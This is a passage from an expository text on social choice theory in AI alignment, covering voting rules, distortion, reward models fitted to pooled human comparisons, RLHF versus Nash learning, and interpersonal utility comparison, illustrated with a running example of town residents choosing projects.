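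The averaged model chose the same outcome as a Borda vote among the individual models in about 98% of test cases with two outcomes and about 95% of those with ten, so averaging changed few verdicts. This agreement doesn't show that the individual models predicted people's judgments accurately, and 14 answers are few for estimating weights on more than 20 features.

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton later criticized averaging in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023). They studied a population of two groups with opposing preferences and found that the smaller group got its way in less than its proportionate share of the disputed cases, even when everyone reported honestly. When people reported strategically and their strategies reached a stable outcome, the majority won every dispute.

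*WeBuildAI* (2019), by Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, kept the individual models separate and had them vote. The project was carried out with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that matches donated food with organisations that can use it. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff built models of how they thought the food should be distributed, either by choosing between pairs of recipients or by writing scoring rules. For each donation, the models ranked the possible recipients, and Borda's method combined the rankings into recommendations for a human dispatcher. The participants also helped decide how much each group's votes should count. On average, they gave 46% of the weight to staff, 24% to recipients, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors.

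Unlike visitors to the Moral Machine, participants in WeBuildAI could inspect their models and choose the version that represented them better, which made wrong predictions easier to catch. But someone in Ana's position would still have had to approve a model that ranked every recipient.

More recent work uses language models to simulate people from much richer information. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The simulations predicted participants' answers to a large social survey 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. A simulation of Ana might predict just as well which she would pick if the town's system made her choose between the park and the library, but that would only be a prediction of a forced choice.

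## How well can a system do if it knows only rankings?

The voting rules in the previous section can pick different winners from the same rankings, and their formal conditions don't measure how much worse a bad pick is than the best option. To measure this, theorists suppose that each principal gets some amount of welfare from each option, on a shared scale, and that the system receives only each principal's ranking of the options by welfare. The distortion of a rule is the largest possible ratio of the best achievable total welfare to the total welfare of the option the rule picks. Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced the measure in 2006.

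Suppose 100 principals choose between X and Y. Fifty-one value X at 0.51 and Y at 0.49, while the other 49 value X at 0 and Y at 1. Majority rule picks X, which is worth 51 × 0.51 = 26.01 in total. Y is worth 51 × 0.49 + 49 = 73.99, about 2.8 times as much. A system that knows only the rankings can't detect this, because the rankings would be the same if the 51 cared a great deal and the 49 hardly at all.

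With two options, majority rule can't do much worse than this if each person's values are never negative and add up to 1. At least half the voters prefer the winner, and each of them values it at 0.5 or more, so it is worth at least a quarter of the total. The loser is worth at most three quarters, so the ratio of its value to the winner's is at most 3. Without a limit on the values, the ratio could be any size, because the 49 might value Y at a million.

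A coin toss would do better in this example. Each person's two values add up to 1, so the toss has an expected total of 50, and the ratio falls to about 1.5. But the toss would do worse than majority rule if everyone cared only about X.

### How losses grow with the number of options

Suppose 100 people choose among ten projects, each of which is the first choice of ten people, and a plurality vote breaks the tie in favour of X. X's ten supporters might value all ten projects at about 0.1 each, while nobody else values X at all, so X is worth about 1 in total. Another project, Y, might be worth 1 to each of its ten supporters, about 0.5 to each of the 80 people who rank it second, and about 0.1 to each of X's supporters. Y's total is then about 10 + 40 + 1 = 51, which is 51 times X's total.

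Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, report that distortion grows at least as fast as the square of the number of options for every deterministic rule (one that never uses chance). Plurality does as well as any deterministic rule. For randomised rules, distortion grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of options. Going from 10 options to 1,000 multiplies the deterministic bound by 10,000 and the randomised bound by 10.

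Borda's method has infinite distortion, as does every rule that picks the option that beats each of the others head to head whenever there is one. Suppose one person ranks four options A, X, B, C, another ranks them B, X, C, A, and a third ranks them C, X, A, B. X wins under Borda and beats each of the others two votes to one. But if each person cares only about their first choice, X is worth nothing to anyone. Gölz and colleagues count such results against the framework because it favours the plurality rule, which social choice theorists widely disregard.

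In the town, the worst case depends on the ranking the system recorded for Ana. Suppose it forced her to choose and stored P+, L, P, N. If each resident's values add up to 1, L could be worth up to three times as much as P+, while P+ could be worth up to nine times as much as L. The factor of nine arises when Ben and Ana care only about P+, and Chloe values all four projects almost equally, at about 0.25 each. P+ is then worth about 2.25 and L only about 0.25. P+ therefore looks like the safer choice, but if Ana had put L first, the two factors would have swapped. If the system leaves her gap open and allows for every way of completing her ranking, either project could be worth up to nine times as much as the other, so distortion gives it no reason to favour one.

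The worst case is much milder under metric distortion, which treats people and options as points in a space and measures how badly an option serves each person by their distance from it. Suppose half the people stand midway between X and Y, which are one unit apart, and the other half stand at Y. If the midway group votes for X and the rule breaks the tie in favor of X, the average distance is 0.75, three times the 0.25 that Y would give. A deterministic rule therefore can't guarantee a ratio below 3. Vasilis Gkatzelis, Daniel Halpern and Nisarg Shah proved in 2020 that a deterministic rule can achieve 3 for any number of options.

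Treating preferences as distances restricts what people can want. Distances obey the triangle inequality, so if Ana would be delighted with either a park or a library, and Ben would be delighted with a park, then Ben must also be fairly happy with a library. Gölz and colleagues point out that real preferences needn't follow this pattern.

### What a reward model computes from pooled answers

Developers who train a chatbot from human feedback usually pool many people's comparisons and fit a single reward model to them. The Bradley-Terry model gives each option a reward r and assumes that people choose x over y with probability

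1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y))).

Training finds the rewards that make the recorded answers most likely. Suppose Ben and Chloe compare each pair from P+, P and L equally often. They always choose P+ over P, while their answers on the other two pairs split evenly. The best-fitting rewards are about 0.76 for P+, 0 for L and −0.76 for P. The model therefore predicts that P+ will beat L 68% of the time, although it won only half of those comparisons. A single reward per project can't reproduce all three results, and the answers about P have raised the reward for P+.

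The same effect gave P+ its lead under Borda. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a model fitted this way ranks options by their Borda scores, where an option's score is its average chance of beating the other options. At the best fit, each option's predicted share of wins equals its actual share, because otherwise raising or lowering its reward would improve the fit. The predicted share rises with the reward, by the same formula for every option, so an option with a higher actual share has a higher reward.

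The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) sets out three conditions for the link. The system must have enough answers to determine the true share of wins for every pair of responses. The model must be able to give each response any reward, whatever rewards the others have. The developers must draw both responses in a comparison independently from the same pool. Responses that appear more often in the pool count for more as opponents.

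The result therefore depends on which responses are in the pool, just as it depended on the council's list. Chatbots often produce many paraphrases of one answer, and each paraphrase adds another response to compare against. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to a response with many close neighbours in the pool. With these weights, adding a near-copy hardly changes any reward, but developers still have to decide how to measure closeness.

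Many developers replace a divided vote on a pair of options with the majority's answer before they fit the model. According to Halpern and colleagues, this changes the voting rule the model follows from Borda's to Copeland's. Someone who reads only the training objective wouldn't notice the change.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example of how pooling feedback can hide a conflict between users. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These customers prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. Most users gain slightly, but the students who need the grants lose a lot. The researchers propose learning a distribution of possible scores for each response, because a wide distribution can reveal a conflict that a single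 score hides. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and the method detected the conflict without labels for which standard each rater had used.

### Do inconsistent answers reveal how much people care?

Rankings contain no information about strength of preference, but repeated choices might. If people choose less consistently when the difference matters less to them, the share of votes for a response says something about how strongly people feel. Gölz and colleagues study how far this helps. They assume that everyone values each response between 0 and 1, and that a person picks x over y with probability

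1 / (1 + e^−β(u(x) − u(y))),

where u is that person's own utility and β measures consistency. At β = 4.6, a person picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 about 99% of the time.

The system still can't recover total welfare, even from unlimited answers. Suppose 19 people in 100 value response A at 1 and B at 0, while the other 81 value B at 0.1 and A at 0. If everyone has the same β and the 19 pick A 99% of the time, the 81 pick it 39% of the time, so A wins about half of all comparisons. But A is worth 19 in total and B only about 8. Each of the 19 has ten times as much at stake as each of the 81, yet their answers are only about four times as far from an even split.

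If there are many responses like B, and each person answers only one question, the system has no way to tell which one is A. Every pair splits evenly, so it can only guess. Gölz and colleagues use a case like this to prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

when the number of responses is large. At β = 4.6, D is about 2.3. That is far better than the classic bounds, and it doesn't grow with the number of options. The improvement comes from assuming that inconsistency reflects weak preferences. Ana's forced choices would break the assumption, because she can waver when both projects matter a lot to her.

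The table compares three training methods under these assumptions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard method. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chatbot on the comparisons without building a separate reward model, and gives the same result as RLHF in this analysis. Nash learning from human feedback treats training as a game between policies, which give the probability of each response.

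| Method | Distortion with no limit on change | Distortion when the policy must stay near the original model |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | At most D²; at least about β when β is large | Can grow exponentially with β |
| Nash learning | D | D |
| Any method, one answer per person | At least D | At least D |

Nash learning looks for a policy whose responses win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other permitted policy. Such a policy exists even when majorities form a cycle. For Ben, Chloe and Eve, whose votes form a cycle, the policy picks each project with probability one third. For Ben and Chloe alone, any mixture of P+ and L qualifies, and the policy never picks P. The answers about P no longer give P+ an advantage over L.

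The guarantee of D holds because the Nash policy wins at least half the time against the policy with the highest average welfare, even though the system doesn't know which policy that is. All values lie between 0 and 1, so the curve that turns differences in value into choices can bend only so far from a straight line. A policy much worse than the best one would therefore lose more than half its comparisons with it. Borda's winner only has to do well against the average response in the pool. Relating it to the best response takes two steps, each of which can lose a factor of D, so its bound is D², or 5.5 at β = 4.6.

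### What changes when the model must stay near its starting point

During training, developers usually limit or penalise the new policy's Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model. This divergence is large when the new policy often gives responses the original would rarely give. Limiting or penalising it can make an otherwise harmless error in the rewards harmful.

Suppose 96 people in 100 value response A at 0.22, B at 0 and C at 1, while the other four value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. Almost all the comparisons are between C and one of the other two responses. At β = 4.6, B beats C 4.9% of the time, mainly because of the four people who favour B, and A beats C 4.6% of the time. The reward model therefore ranks B above A.

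If training could choose C, the order of A and B wouldn't matter. But suppose the original model gives A and B about half the time each and almost never gives C. The KL limit then prevents the policy from moving to C but lets it move almost entirely to A or B. RLHF moves it to B, which is worth 4 in total, although it could have moved to A, which is worth 21. In a similar example where people pick the worthless response once in 10,000 times, the ratio between the two totals exceeds 300.

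Nash learning avoids this because it compares the policy directly with others that satisfy the same limit. It would use the few direct comparisons between A and B, most of which favour A. Its distortion is still at most D relative to the best policy within the limit.

The example depends on a large mismatch between the responses that people compare and those the original model tends to give. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the two match. They also show that its distortion can be unbounded if developers don't draw the two responses in a pair independently. They raise this concern about Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models that is fitted to users' votes with a Bradley-Terry model, because the site shows users new and highly ranked models more often.

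Low distortion limits the loss in total welfare, but individuals can still fare badly. Halpern and colleagues note that one answer per person can't distinguish a population that is indifferent between two responses from one that is bitterly split, since both produce a 50–50 vote. A system designed to avoid bitter splits would need to tell these populations apart. They cite work showing that two answers per person can be enough to identify the types of voter, under additional assumptions about how people's preferences relate to features of the responses.

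### How training can reverse a unanimous preference

In the results so far, each response's reward could be set separately. A reward model used in practice calculates rewards from features of each response, so that it can score responses nobody has compared. Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that such a model can rank two responses in the opposite order from everyone who supplied the data, even when it fits their data as well as it can.

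Suppose two features describe each response, and the model's reward is a weighted sum of them. Two thirds of the people judge a response by adding the features together. The other third want the first feature to be as low as possible and ignore the second. They compare three responses:

| Response | First feature | Second feature | Majority's score | Minority's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
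| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two groups rank the responses in opposite orders, and the majority's preferred response wins every pair by the same margin. The best-fitting rewards are therefore evenly spaced, with A as far above B as B is above C. The only weighted sum that produces this spacing gives the first feature a positive weight and the second a weight of zero.

Ge and colleagues then give each response a near-copy. The copy of C is slightly lower on the first feature and higher on the second by a larger amount. The majority prefers the copy because its sum is higher, and the minority prefers it because its first feature is lower. But the reward gives the second feature almost no weight, so it ranks the copy below C. Getting this pair wrong adds almost nothing to the training loss, because the two responses are so similar that any reasonable weights would give them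 nearly equal rewards. Comparisons with larger differences between the responses determine the weights instead.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) argue in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that the failure is more relevant when developers train a model on a few written principles than when they use hundreds of raters, who rarely all agree. The paper treats each principle as a voter, so the failure means that a response could be less helpful and more toxic than another and still earn a higher reward.

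Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the problem can persist even with a more flexible reward model. The reward can be a polynomial in the features with any maximum degree, as long as that degree is fixed in advance. Their counterexample needs only two features and three voters, two of whom agree on everything. For a maximum degree of d, it uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. They position the responses so that a simple reward fits the disputed comparisons perfectly and no other polynomial of degree at most d fits them equally well. A pair of nearly identical responses then plays the same role as C and its copy.

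Hollender and Kraiczy prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer, any fixed width of at least two, and suitably bounded weights. In both proofs, they fix the model's capacity before choosing the responses. A sufficiently flexible polynomial could give each of those 112 responses its own reward, which would restore unanimity for that dataset, but unanimity would still fail on another dataset. They conjecture that deeper networks and transformers of fixed size have the same weakness, but they haven't proved it. Their carefully placed responses also don't show how often unanimity fails in practice.

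Their remedy is to change the data. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, they represent each comparison as an arrow from one response's features to the other's. If the arrows all have the same length and point in every direction equally often, the trained reward agrees with every unanimous preference, including those about responses outside the data, as long as at least two voters want different things.

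The proof uses the symmetry of such data. Each voter also has a direction, which points towards the features they want more of. Among rewards of the same size, the fit to a voter's answers depends only on how closely the reward's direction matches the voter's. If a reward goes against a change that all the voters would welcome, tilting it towards that change brings it closer to every voter's direction and improves the fit for all of them, so the original reward can't have been the best fit.

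The lengths of the comparisons may also vary, as long as they vary in the same way for every direction and every voter. But Hollender and Kraiczy give a case where the directions are evenly spread, comparisons are longer in some directions than in others, and unanimity fails. Developers can equalise the lengths by rescaling each comparison during training, but they may need to reweight the data or collect more to cover all directions. The theorem applies to an ideal, continuous spread of comparisons and doesn't establish how many real ones would come close enough. It also doesn't cover the polynomial and neural rewards for which Hollender and Kraiczy proved failures.

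The remedy doesn't make the reward follow the majority either. With two groups of voters, the reward would have to switch abruptly from one group's direction to the other's when the majority changed. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest that a compromise between the two directions may often be better.

### Combining whole policies

A system that runs a town's services makes many decisions whose effects build on one another, and the residents may disagree about its behaviour as a whole. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) models this as a Markov decision process, in which the system is always in one of several states and its actions affect which state comes next. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Each principal has their own reward function and prefers policies with a higher expected reward.

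The simplest way to combine the rewards is to add them up and find the policy with the highest total, but the result depends on an arbitrary choice of scale for each person. If the system infers a person's rewards from their behaviour, it can't tell a set of rewards from one twice as large, because both make the same policy best for that person. Suppose it gives P+ a score of 3 for Ben and 2 for Chloe, and L a score of 1 for Ben and 3 for Chloe. P+ wins by 5 to 4. If the system triples Chloe's scores, which leaves her preferences unchanged, L wins by 10 to 9.

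Ranks don't depend on the scale of a person's rewards, but the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states, so the system can't rank them all. Alamdari and colleagues replace rank with volume. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state. Together, these points form a many-sided solid. A person's rank for a policy is the share of the solid's volume that contains policies they like no better than that one. Doubling the person's rewards doesn't change this share.

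Suppose the system divides its time between parks and libraries. Ben wants all of it spent on parks, and Chloe wants all of it spent on libraries. Ben would prefer a policy that spends 70% of the time on parks to 70% of the possible policies, and Chloe would prefer it to 30% of them.

Alamdari and colleagues use this idea to adapt two standards of fairness. One, the proportional veto core, gives a group with a certain share of the principals the power to veto the same share of the policies. To find a policy that survives every such veto, the system lets each of n principals in turn remove the 1/n of the volume they like least, then chooses from what remains. This limits each person's power to object, whereas under the Pareto rule one objector could block any comparison.

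Under the other standard, quantile fairness, the system looks for a policy that every principal ranks above as large a share of the solid as possible. Alamdari and colleagues prove that there is always a policy that every principal ranks above at least 1/e (about 37%) of the solid's volume, however many principals there are. The policy at the solid's centre of mass achieves this without using anyone's preferences. The system can often do better by searching for the highest share it can guarantee every principal.

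A system can't always find a policy that every principal ranks above more than 4/9 of the possible policies, measured by volume. Suppose it divides its time among three activities, and three principals each oppose a different one. Every policy gives at least a third of the time to some activity, and the principal who opposes that activity can rank the policy above at most 4/9 of the possible policies. An equal split gives all three principals exactly 4/9.

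Three voting rules also work in this setting. Plurality picks the policy that the most principals rank first. Approval voting picks the policy that the most principals rank above a chosen share of the volume, such as 90%. Borda's method adds up the principals' ranks. A policy that everyone ranks above a share q of the volume has at least q times the highest possible Borda score.

Using volume stops the result from depending on each person's scale, but it still depends on how the system describes its options. If the system splits library work into two activities that Ben and Chloe regard as equivalent, the solid becomes a triangle with more of its area near the policies that favour libraries. Quantile fairness then gives parks about 29% of the time instead of half. Borda had a similar problem when the council added a shorter library plan to its list.

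The voting rules are also harder to compute here than when the options form a short list. Unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no fast algorithm can guarantee a policy with much more than 1/√n of the highest possible plurality score among n principals. Approval voting is NP-hard when the required share is above 7/8, but easy when it is below 1/e, because some policy then satisfies everyone. How hard Borda's method is to compute remains an open question. Fast algorithms can, however, satisfy the two fairness standards as closely as needed.

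Alamdari and colleagues tested the rules in a simulation of five warehouses. Each warehouse could be normal, at risk or having an incident, and the system could inspect at most one at a time, which gives 243 states and six actions. The simulated principals cared about different warehouses and had rewards on randomly chosen scales. In one setting, each of five principals cared about a single warehouse, and in the other, ten principals cared about random subsets of the warehouses.

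The table shows average results from ten simulated cases in each setting. The researchers first rescaled each principal's result so that 0 was that principal's worst possible policy and 1 was the best. The Gini index measures inequality, with 0 meaning that everyone did equally well. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the results, so it is low if anyone does very badly.

| Rule | Gini, 5 principals | Nash welfare, 5 principals | Gini, 10 principals | Nash welfare, 10 principals |
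|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total reward | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Best result for the worst-off | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| 90% approval | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Borda | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Quantile fairness | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

Maximising the total almost ignored one principal. Even the rule meant to help the worst-off gave unequal results, because it used the arbitrary scales to judge who was worst off. Quantile fairness produced the most equal results, while Borda had slightly higher Nash welfare among the ten principals.

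Each voting rule took less than ten minutes to run, though sampling 500,000 random policies to estimate the volumes took up to two hours per case. Alamdari and colleagues say that problems with more than thousands of principals, states or actions will need better algorithms.

The results confirm that adding up rewards on random scales works badly, but they don't show that ranks work better than rewards on a sensible common scale. The researchers rescaled everyone's results to run from 0 to 1 before measuring fairness, but the two reward-based rules were applied to the original scales. A more even comparison would also have included a rule that maximised the total of the rescaled rewards.

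## How much comparison between principals is needed?

In the warehouse simulation, adding up rewards went badly because each principal's rewards were on a different random scale. To add up Ben's and Chloe's welfare, the system has to know how many of Ben's points one of Chloe's is worth. Other rules need a different kind of comparison between people, and some need none.

Suppose the system has these scores, in which Chloe cares more about the library than she did in earlier examples:

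| Project | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|
| P+ (park with bench) | 3 | 2 |
| P (park) | 2 | 1 |
| L (library hours) | 1 | 5 |
| N (no change) | 0 | 0 |

L has the higher total, 6 to 5. But L leaves Ben at 1, while P+ leaves nobody below 2. Whether either comparison is meaningful depends on what the scores measure.

### What each kind of information permits

Economists describe what a set of scores measures by listing the changes to the scores that would make no real difference, such as converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit. An invariance condition requires the group's ranking to stay the same under all those changes. Amartya Sen pioneered this approach. *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977) compares six such conditions, five of which are in the table.

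| Information | Changes that make no difference | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, no comparison | Anything that keeps the order of each person's own scores | Does Ben prefer P+ to L? |
| Cardinal, no comparison | A new zero and a new unit for each person | Does Ben care more about the bench than about having P instead of L? |
| Comparable levels | Anything that keeps the order of all the scores, applied to everyone alike | Would Ben be worse off with L than Chloe with P+? |
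| Comparable gains | A new zero for each person and a new unit for everyone | Would Chloe gain more from L than Ben would lose? |
| Comparable levels and gains | A new zero and a new unit for everyone | Both of the last two |

If we add 10 to all of Ben's scores, L still has the higher total, 16 to 15. But Chloe is now worse off than Ben under both projects, and she prefers L, so the maximin rule, which picks the option that is best for whoever is worst off, switches from P+ to L. Maximin therefore needs comparable levels. If we instead lower Chloe's original score of 5 for L to 3.5, the order of all the scores stays the same, so maximin still picks P+. But L's total falls to 4.5, below P+'s 5. Adding up utilities therefore needs comparable gains.

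Cardinal scores without comparison are no more useful than rankings if the rule also satisfies Arrow's independence condition. Independence lets the rule use only each person's scores for the two options it is comparing. We can turn Ben's scores of 3 and 1 into 100 and 0, or any other two numbers in the same order, by changing his zero and unit, so only the order counts. Comparing the sizes of his gaps would require his score for a third option, which the rule can't use, so Arrow's theorem still applies.

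A common zero doesn't help either if everyone keeps their own unit. Suppose we double Ben's scores, add 1 to everyone's, and then halve Ben's. Each step is permitted, but Ben's scores have risen by 0.5 and Chloe's by 1, so the zero is no longer common. D'Aspremont and Gevers use this kind of argument to prove that the sixth condition, which covers this case, is equivalent to having no comparison.

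D'Aspremont and Gevers prove that if people's gains can be compared, a rule that satisfies independence, respects unanimity and treats everyone alike must rank options by total utility. If levels can be compared instead, they also require that people who are indifferent between all the options don't affect the ranking, and that the rule doesn't always favour the best-off. The only rule left is leximin, which works like maximin but breaks ties by looking at the next worst-off person. Leximin puts even the smallest gain to the worst-off person ahead of any loss to any number of people who remain better off, because the size of a gain can't be judged from levels alone.

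In all these results, independence and unanimity together make the rule ignore everything except the utility scores. If a dispute about a park and a dispute about surgery had the same scores, the rule would have to settle them the same way. Hammond (1996), in *Roberts' Weak Welfarism Theorem*, credits this finding to d'Aspremont and Gevers and to Sen, and corrects a related theorem that Kevin Roberts published in 1980.

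Even full comparability wouldn't settle the town's choice, because the total favours L and leximin favours P+. The two rules differ in how much weight they give to inequality. Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026), in *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, propose allowing partial rankings in cases like this, so that people who disagree about inequality can still act on the comparisons they agree on.

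### Comparing people within bounds

Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, observes that economists had mostly assumed either full comparability or none, although many everyday judgements need something in between. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, recalls Sen's example of asking whether Nero gained more from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost. You can answer this without knowing exactly how Nero's pleasure compares with a Roman's suffering. Sen adds up weighted utilities using every set of weights that might be right, and ranks one option above another only when every set gives that ranking.

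Let λ be the value of one unit of Chloe's utility in units of Ben's, and suppose the system can establish only that λ is between 0.5 and 2. A change that raises Ben's utility by 3 and lowers Chloe's by 1 is worth 3 − λ, which is between 1 and 2.5, so it is an improvement. A change that raises Ben's utility by 1 and lowers Chloe's by 1 is worth 1 − λ, which is between −1 and 0.5, so the system can't determine whether it is an improvement.

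In the town, moving from P to L is worth 4λ − 1, because Chloe gains 4 and Ben loses 1. Moving from P+ to L is worth 3λ − 2. The table shows how the ranking becomes more complete as the bounds on λ narrow.

| Bounds on λ | L compared with P | L compared with P+ |
|---|---|---|
| Any positive value | Unranked | Unranked |
| 1/5 to 5 | Unranked (−0.2 to 19) | Unranked (−1.4 to 13) |
| 1/2 to 2 | L is better (1 to 7) | Unranked (−0.5 to 4) |
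| 3/4 to 4/3 | L is better (2 to 4.3) | L is better (0.25 to 2) |
| Exactly 1 | L is better (3) | L is better (1) |

The first row is the Pareto rule, and the last is ordinary utilitarian addition. Narrowing the bounds never reverses a comparison, although it can occasionally turn one into a tie. To put L above P+, the system only has to establish that λ is more than two thirds, so asking about the upper bound wouldn't help.

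*Degrees of Cardinality and Aggregate Partial Orderings* (Blackorby, 1975) develops a related procedure in which a person's weight can vary. In one sense, the more strongly someone feels about a pair of options, the more say they have over it.

These calculations leave out Ana, who has two utility functions. The first assigns 3 to P+, 2 to P and 1 to L, and the second assigns 2 to P+, 1 to P and 3 to L. Suppose the system knows that a unit is worth the same for all three residents. Ben and Chloe together gain 1 from having L instead of P+. Ana loses 2 by her first function and gains 1 by her second, so the total change is either −1 or 2. The pair is unranked again, even though the system can compare people perfectly, because Ana herself can't rank L against P+. L does beat P, because having L instead of P raises the total by 2 with Ana's first function and by 5 with her second.

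Rough comparisons can be enough for large decisions. Pivato (2011), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparison of welfare gains*, gives an example in which Juan has $128 and Sue has $2,047. The government takes $1,023 from Sue and gives Juan $385, wasting the other $638. Suppose each doubling of a person's money does them the same amount of good, but we know only that a doubling is worth at most twice as much to one of them as to the other. Juan ends up with slightly more than four times his original money, so he gains more than two doublings. Sue keeps slightly more than half of hers, so she loses less than one. Even if a doubling matters twice as much to Sue, Juan gains more than she loses.

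Pivato also shows that this verdict doesn't depend on one particular method of aggregation. Every ranking of social changes favours the transfer if it treats people alike, respects unanimity and is consistent when one change follows another. More generally, under certain technical conditions, all such rankings include every comparison on which the possible utility totals agree.

But his version of unanimity already assumes that a change should be judged by how much each person gains, however well off they were to begin with, and a defender of leximin would reject that. Juan's poverty counts in the example only because extra money does more good for someone who has little.

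### Fixing the scale by convention

If the system can't find out how people's utilities compare, its designers can choose a common scale. The usual choice, called relative utilitarianism, gives each person's worst option a score of 0 and their best option a score of 1, then adds up the scores.

Suppose two other residents, Fay and Gus, are choosing between four options:

| Option | Fay | Gus |
|---|---|---|
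| w | 1 | 0 |
| x | 0.05 | 1 |
| y | 0 | 1 |
| z | 0 | 0 |

Both already use the full range from 0 to 1, so x wins with 1.05, against 1 for w and 1 for y. But designers could equalise something other than the range. Sen pointed out that giving each person's worst option 0 and making their scores add up to 1 looks just as fair, and the classic distortion results use this scale. With four options for everyone, Sen's scale has the same effect as equalising the gap between each person's average and worst scores. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord argue in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* for equalising the variance, a measure of how spread out someone's utilities are.

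| What the designers equalise | Total for w | Total for x | Total for y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.00 | x |
| Gap between best and average | 1.36 | 2.07 | 2.00 | x |
| Gap between average and worst | 3.81 | 2.19 | 2.00 | w |
| Variance | 2.35 | 2.12 | 2.00 | w |
| Average gap between two options | 1.97 | 1.60 | 1.50 | w |

Fay values three of the four options at almost nothing, so her scores have less variance than Gus's. Equalising the variance stretches her scale more than his, and w wins.

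Equalising the range is simple, and nobody can get extra weight by claiming enormous stakes. It also has a formal justification. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) reports that Dhillon and Mertens characterised relative utilitarianism in 1999 using a weakened form of Arrow's independence condition and some further axioms.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord object that the range depends only on the two extremes. They mostly discuss moral theories, which raise the same problem when someone is unsure which theory is right. Their example is Sophie, who is 99% confident in a version of utilitarianism whose worst case is ten billion lives of agony. She gives the other 1% to a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying. If the two theories have equal ranges, the lie is as bad on one theory as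 those ten billion lives are on the other. Even at 1% confidence, that outweighs her family's lives, so she mustn't lie. Similarly, a person who considers every project either fine or terrible would have far more influence over everyday choices than someone who saves the ends of the scale for rare extremes.

*Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons* looks for a way to scale the utilities of different people or theories so that each has an "equal say". It formalises this idea in two ways and finds that, of the measures it considers, only variance follows from reasonable assumptions in both. It endorses variance tentatively, and *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an essay by a collaborator on the problem, says the search for a principled scale failed "in a certain sense".

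Under all these conventions, the result depends on which options are on the list. If the council drops z, which neither Fay nor Gus prefers to anything else, equalising the variance selects x instead of w, by 2.23 to 2.17. Equalising the ranges selects the same option with or without z, but it switches to w if the council adds an option that Fay values at 0 and Gus at −1, because Gus's other scores then move closer together. With only two options, each convention gives everyone who has a preference the same gap between their two scores, so the result is a majority vote. If Ben, Chloe and Eve chose between two projects at a time, their three separate choices would form the same cycle as before.

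For this reason, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer to set each scale once, using all the choices a person might face. Some choices can then matter more to one person than to another, and the cycle disappears. But the system would need to know how each person values a huge number of options and how likely each choice is. They accept this practical difficulty because they aim to define the right answer rather than design a procedure.

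People can also gain by lying. Under equal variances, Gus can claim that y is worthless to him. This reduces the variance of his scores, so the system scales them up, and x beats w by 2.43 to 2.35. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* states that no convention of this kind that respects unanimity and has no dictator can rule out such lies or satisfy independence.

Using money as the common scale has a different drawback. In *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (2009), Pivato points out that judging people's preferences by what they would pay favours the rich, who usually give up less welfare with each dollar. In *Intensinist Social Welfare and Ordinal Intensity-Efficient Allocations* (2020), people report only which of their preferences are stronger, rather than full utilities, and a generalised version of Borda's method compares the strengths by rank. This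 could keep a weak preference for the bench from counting as much as a strong one.

### The Nash product

The Nash product doesn't require a common unit. The system first decides what would happen if the principals couldn't agree, called the disagreement point. It then calculates how much each person would gain from an option over that outcome, multiplies the gains together, and picks the option with the highest product. Tripling all of Chloe's scores triples every product, so the winner stays the same. Adding 10 to all of Ben's scores has no effect either, because his score at the disagreement point also rises by 10.

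If the town would do nothing without an agreement, P+ has a product of 3 × 2 = 6 and L has 1 × 5 = 5, so P+ wins even though L has the higher total. But suppose the council would instead buy some new library books, worth 1 to Chloe and nothing to Ben. Chloe then gains only 1 from P+ and 4 from L, so the products become 3 and 4, and L wins. The projects and everyone's preferences are the same, but Chloe now gets her way because she has less to lose if the talks fail.

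The effect is similar if the council can draw lots. If p is the chance of choosing P+ and the alternative is to do nothing, the product is (1 + 2p)(5 − 3p), which is highest when p is 7/12. If the alternative is the book fund, the best value of p falls to 5/12.

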